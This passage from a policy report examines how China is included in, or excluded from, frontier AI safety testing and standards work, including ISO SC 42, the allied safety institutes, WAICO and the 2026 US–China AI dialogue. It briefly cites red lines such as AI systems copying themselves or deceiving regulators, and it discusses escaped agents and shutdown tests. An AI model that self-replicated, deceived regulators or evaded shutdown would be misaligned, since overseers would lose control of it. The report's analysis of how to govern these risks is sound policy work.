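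This version is easier for the Chinese developer to accept because a laboratory in Beijing could run the test and a Chinese regulator could decide what to do about the result. The committee would have to let testers replace the simulated network as models improve, since the original would probably be too easy by the time ISO published the standard. The committee would also move faster if Chinese engineers had already tried the procedure and pointed out its problems, which would be possible only if the ten institutes had shown it to them before the vote.

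## What happens when Chinese experts are left out

Chinese engineers can point out problems in a hacking test only if they can see it. Drafts at ISO and IEC have to be shared with China, because its national body receives them. The network of AI safety institutes chooses who sees its work, and China has never been a member.

### Where Chinese experts take part

| Body or event | Date | Chinese participation |
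|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 2018 to now | Votes, sends experts and leads projects |
| 3GPP | Throughout 5G and early 6G work | Companies take part, despite disruption in 2019 and 2020 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Since 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023 | Government signed the declaration |
| International scientific report on AI safety | Interim version, May 2024 | One of 30 countries involved |
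| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Zhipu signed the company pledges, but the government did not join the governments' statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Government signed the statement, while the United States and Britain did not |
| Frontier Model Forum | Since July 2023 | No Chinese member |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Since November 2024 | Not a member |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | November 2026 | Not a signatory |

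The formal standards bodies have kept their Chinese members, but there are gaps in Chinese participation in the groups that develop tests for frontier models and discuss what a bad result should mean. US export controls also hinder committee work less than they did in 2019, because the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese ones on standards, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

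China's absence from an international effort doesn't always mean that it was excluded. The founders of the institutes' network chose its members, but any government could have joined the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, and neither China nor the United States was among the original signatories.

China also had no obvious institute to send to the network, because several universities, laboratories and government institutes share the work that CAISI does in the United States. Some of them began to present themselves abroad as a single body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025, three months after the network's first meeting.

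Individual researchers cooperate much more than governments do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China work together more than those in any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers. But most American safety research still has no foreign co-author, and co-writing a paper does not give a Chinese researcher a say in tests run by allied countries.

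### Tests that misjudge Chinese models

An allied institute can download an open-weight model and test it without help from Chinese experts, as CAISI has done several times, but it may not know how to get the best performance out of the model. Small changes can matter a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks.

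Suppose a Chinese model is tested against the earlier threshold of a 20 percent success rate on a simulated network attack. It succeeds in 30 percent of attempts with the settings its developer would choose, but in only 10 percent with the institutes' settings. After 100 attempts, the institutes would have a 0.2 percent chance of flagging it. More attempts would make them even more likely to miss it, because repetition reduces the effect of luck but does not correct poor settings.

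English-only tests can also miss problems. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English, and a model's safeguards could differ between languages in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation could be especially useful for multilingual testing, which needs people who know the languages and cultures well.

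Institutes can partly solve these problems by hiring Chinese speakers and using the recommended settings that developers of open-weight models often publish. Closed models are harder to test. Alibaba, for example, has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private, so foreign institutes can test only what its public service allows. Before release, outsiders can't test either kind of model without the developer's permission. Leaving Chinese experts out therefore does the most damage before release, when a test could still stop a dangerous model from coming out.

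### Words that mean different things

People writing separate documents may use the same term for different things, and even a joint agreement can leave its meaning open. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a new dialogue in September 2026. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places.

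Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, not AI in general. An engineer who read only the American text might reasonably think the agreement didn't cover a present-day agent breaking into a company's servers.

The word "incident" could cause more trouble than a name that a translator can fix, because people have to agree on what it covers. Chinese rules treat politically forbidden output as a safety problem, so an official in Beijing might count a chatbot that spreads it as a serious incident. An American official would probably expect an incident warning to be about an escaped AI agent or an attack on a power grid.

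SC 42 already has a draft on incident reports, and China and the United States can both vote on it. OpenAI has proposed that allied institutes agree on common severity levels, which could happen sooner. But Chinese authorities would have little reason to adopt those levels, so a warning graded "major" in Beijing might mean something else in Washington.

### Rival requirements and open-weight models

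China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents could include a different shutdown test from the allies' standard. For example, China could require an agent to stop within ten seconds in 300 trials, while the allies could allow a minute but test the agent on more kinds of task. A company selling in both markets would have to pass both tests. That would be expensive but manageable, and two tests might catch more faults than one.

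The larger problem is a model that people use around the world even though it has passed only one of the tests, or neither. Chinese models are already used well beyond China. The Ugandan chatbot is built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, and in October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

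Companies that build on such a model can add filters, but only its original developer can remove hacking material before training or decide not to release the model. If Chinese developers ignore a frontier safety standard, that therefore leaves a safety gap in American and African products built on their models, as well as in Chinese ones.

Inviting Chinese experts would not guarantee that their companies followed the resulting standards. China has had a vote in SC 42 for years, yet its binding rules on AI still mostly concern content. Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills even though its engineers had no part in designing the allied institutes' tests. The better argument for including Chinese experts is that a Chinese regulator can more easily require a test that its own experts understand and helped write.

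### What rivals can safely share

There are good reasons to keep a rival's engineers away from some safety work. A hacking test reveals unpatched flaws, and it may also expose the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability, which can help a developer build a more capable product. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who sees Chinese models that way will not want to share the best American tests with Chinese engineers.

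Bucknall and colleagues give the most careful account of this danger. They ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. They then apply these questions to four areas of work:

| Area | Example | Main danger of sharing | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips or a data centre's security, or a rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
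| Protocols | Common rules for reporting incidents | Governments steer the rules to suit themselves | Write down what both sides already know, and avoid sensitive detail |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety experiments | The rival uses them to build stronger models or inserts a backdoor | Share evaluation software instead of computing power |
| Evaluations | A test of hacking ability | Testing methods improve the rival's models or reveal weaknesses in national systems | Work on the reliability of tests, or on subjects such as false and biased output |

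Based on expert judgement, the paper concludes that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but it does not rule out the other two. It does not estimate how likely a leak is, and it leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. Some of its contributors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding safe topics for them to discuss.

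Cold War history is somewhat encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Later, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. But the United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

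AI testers could set the level of detail they share in a similar way. For the hacking test, China and the United States could agree on what counts as a completed attack, how many attempts to run, how long each may last, and what to report. Each country could keep unpatched flaws and its best prompting methods secret.

The drawback of this division is that if each side hides its best methods, the two may get very different scores for the same model, as in the example of 30 and 10 percent. Each country's testers could instead examine their own developers' models and let the other side check that the reported run took place. Bucknall and colleagues call such checks verifiable audits. They say early trials suggest that testers can keep their questions private while running a test in a secure environment. Checks on the use of computing hardware, which might support a wider agreement, are still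 at an early stage.

The fear of leaks is therefore a strong argument against giving a rival privileged access to models and test systems, but a weak one against letting its experts help write the procedure. Bucknall and colleagues count standards as protocols, the area with the least technical danger. Countries already share requirements in other sensitive fields. ISO, for example, has an international standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that protect secret data, and governments can follow it without revealing how theirs work.

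However, writing protocols involves less new science, so a government has more room to push its own interests, and the quality of the text may suffer. Bucknall and colleagues still think Chinese misuse of the process is the exception rather than the norm.

### China's own organisations

China has proposed its own plans for AI governance without waiting to be invited into other countries' efforts. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international body for AI cooperation.

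A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founding members include China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Outside the state media, Stan (*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026) also reports 29 countries and describes the agreement as a treaty.

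WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. That criticism also applies to the institutes' network and the Frontier Model Forum.

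As of early December 2026, WAICO does not appear to have published any technical standard, test or threshold. Public descriptions of its aims cover development and governance in general terms and include no plan for frontier models. This may be because the organisation is less than five months old.

WAICO need not become a rival to ISO. The 2025 Action Plan directs standards work to ISO, IEC and ITU, and if China keeps to that, WAICO could help poorer members use the standards those bodies write. It could instead endorse Chinese national standards for its members. A WAICO test would then have the same weakness as an allied one, because the American developers of the most capable models would have had no part in it. It would also raise the same question under World Trade Organization rules about whether any country could join without an invitation.

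Countries do not seem to feel they must choose a side. Kazakhstan joined WAICO as a founding member and two months later signed the Finnish-hosted call for control of frontier models. Governments like Kazakhstan's could carry ideas between the two groups.

### Scientific work that has continued

Scientists from both countries have kept working together in public. Through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they issued a statement in Ditchley, England, calling for coordinated action. They then issued one in Beijing that named red lines, including AI systems copying themselves without human approval and AI systems deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they discussed ways to verify claims about AI systems.

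The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities drew on a broader group of experts. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The document's lead contributors included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of the United States, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

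The document divides safety research into three parts. The first is about assessing risks, including better ways to measure them and to test for dangerous capabilities. The second is about building systems that behave as their developers intend, and the third is about monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong. The document also aims to identify work that competitors would want to share because they would all benefit, much as rival aircraft makers exchange safety information.

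A standards committee could use the consensus as a research plan. It addresses the lack of measurement methods that has held back existing standards, and Chinese and Western experts accepted the same list of problems. But a priority such as "measure the risk of loss of control" does not specify a test, a pass mark or a duty to stop. The participants also spoke for themselves, so the consensus did not commit any government to pay for the research.

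### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg's article calls the September 2026 talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they were at most the first of the second Trump administration.

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) that Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. Trump was then resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

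Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. They agreed to create the incident channel and to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, with the next one due in November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

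Analysts expected modest results. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing. She thinks this makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. A warning channel requires less of them than a shared limit on capabilities would, since neither government has to slow its own companies down.

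### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Bessent raised expectations before the November meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the dialogue had come to discussing frontier safety standards.

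After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

Bessent reported a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that chooses one vehicle to attack, but the second might not. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

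Press accounts of the meeting do not report that the two sides exchanged testing practices, defined an incident or opened the channel. Officials may have done some of this in private. The public result was an agreement on military AI that goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but its text has not been published. There is no public agreement yet on testing commercial frontier models.

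The United States and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days earlier, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders also disagreed publicly about governance. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still kept talking and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

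### From a dialogue to a standard

A dialogue on testing practices is not a standard, even if officials exchange every document they have. Each side can learn from the other and then go home and test as before. Nobody outside the room can follow the result, and no developer has to do anything. Turning the exchange into a standard would take several more steps:

1. Agree on terms, such as what counts as an incident, a completed attack or a successful shutdown.
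2. Have testers in both countries run the same procedure on the same models and explain any difference in their scores.
3. Write the procedure down as requirements, with a minimum number of attempts and a fixed format for results.
4. Submit the text to SC 42, where other countries can change it and vote on it.
5. Get regulators or large customers to demand the test, and give someone the job of checking that developers ran it.

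The officials who have led the dialogue cannot do most of this themselves. Bessent runs the Treasury, and He Lifeng is best known for economic policy. CAISI and China's testing institutes would have to handle the technical steps, but the network's current membership keeps their experts apart.

An agreement between the two presidents would not settle the vote in SC 42 either, because US companies that dislike a test could oppose it in the industry-led group that prepares the American position. But a joint proposal that both countries supported would have an unusual advantage, because other members could not dismiss it as one side's attempt to gain markets.

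The joint trial would be the easiest place to begin. It could use two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, that both countries can already download. The models could be tested on a simulated network with flaws that software companies have since fixed. Neither side would have to share secret tests or unreleased models. If the scores matched, SC 42 would have a tested procedure to work from. If they didn't, the testers would know which settings to argue about before anyone had to defend a threshold.
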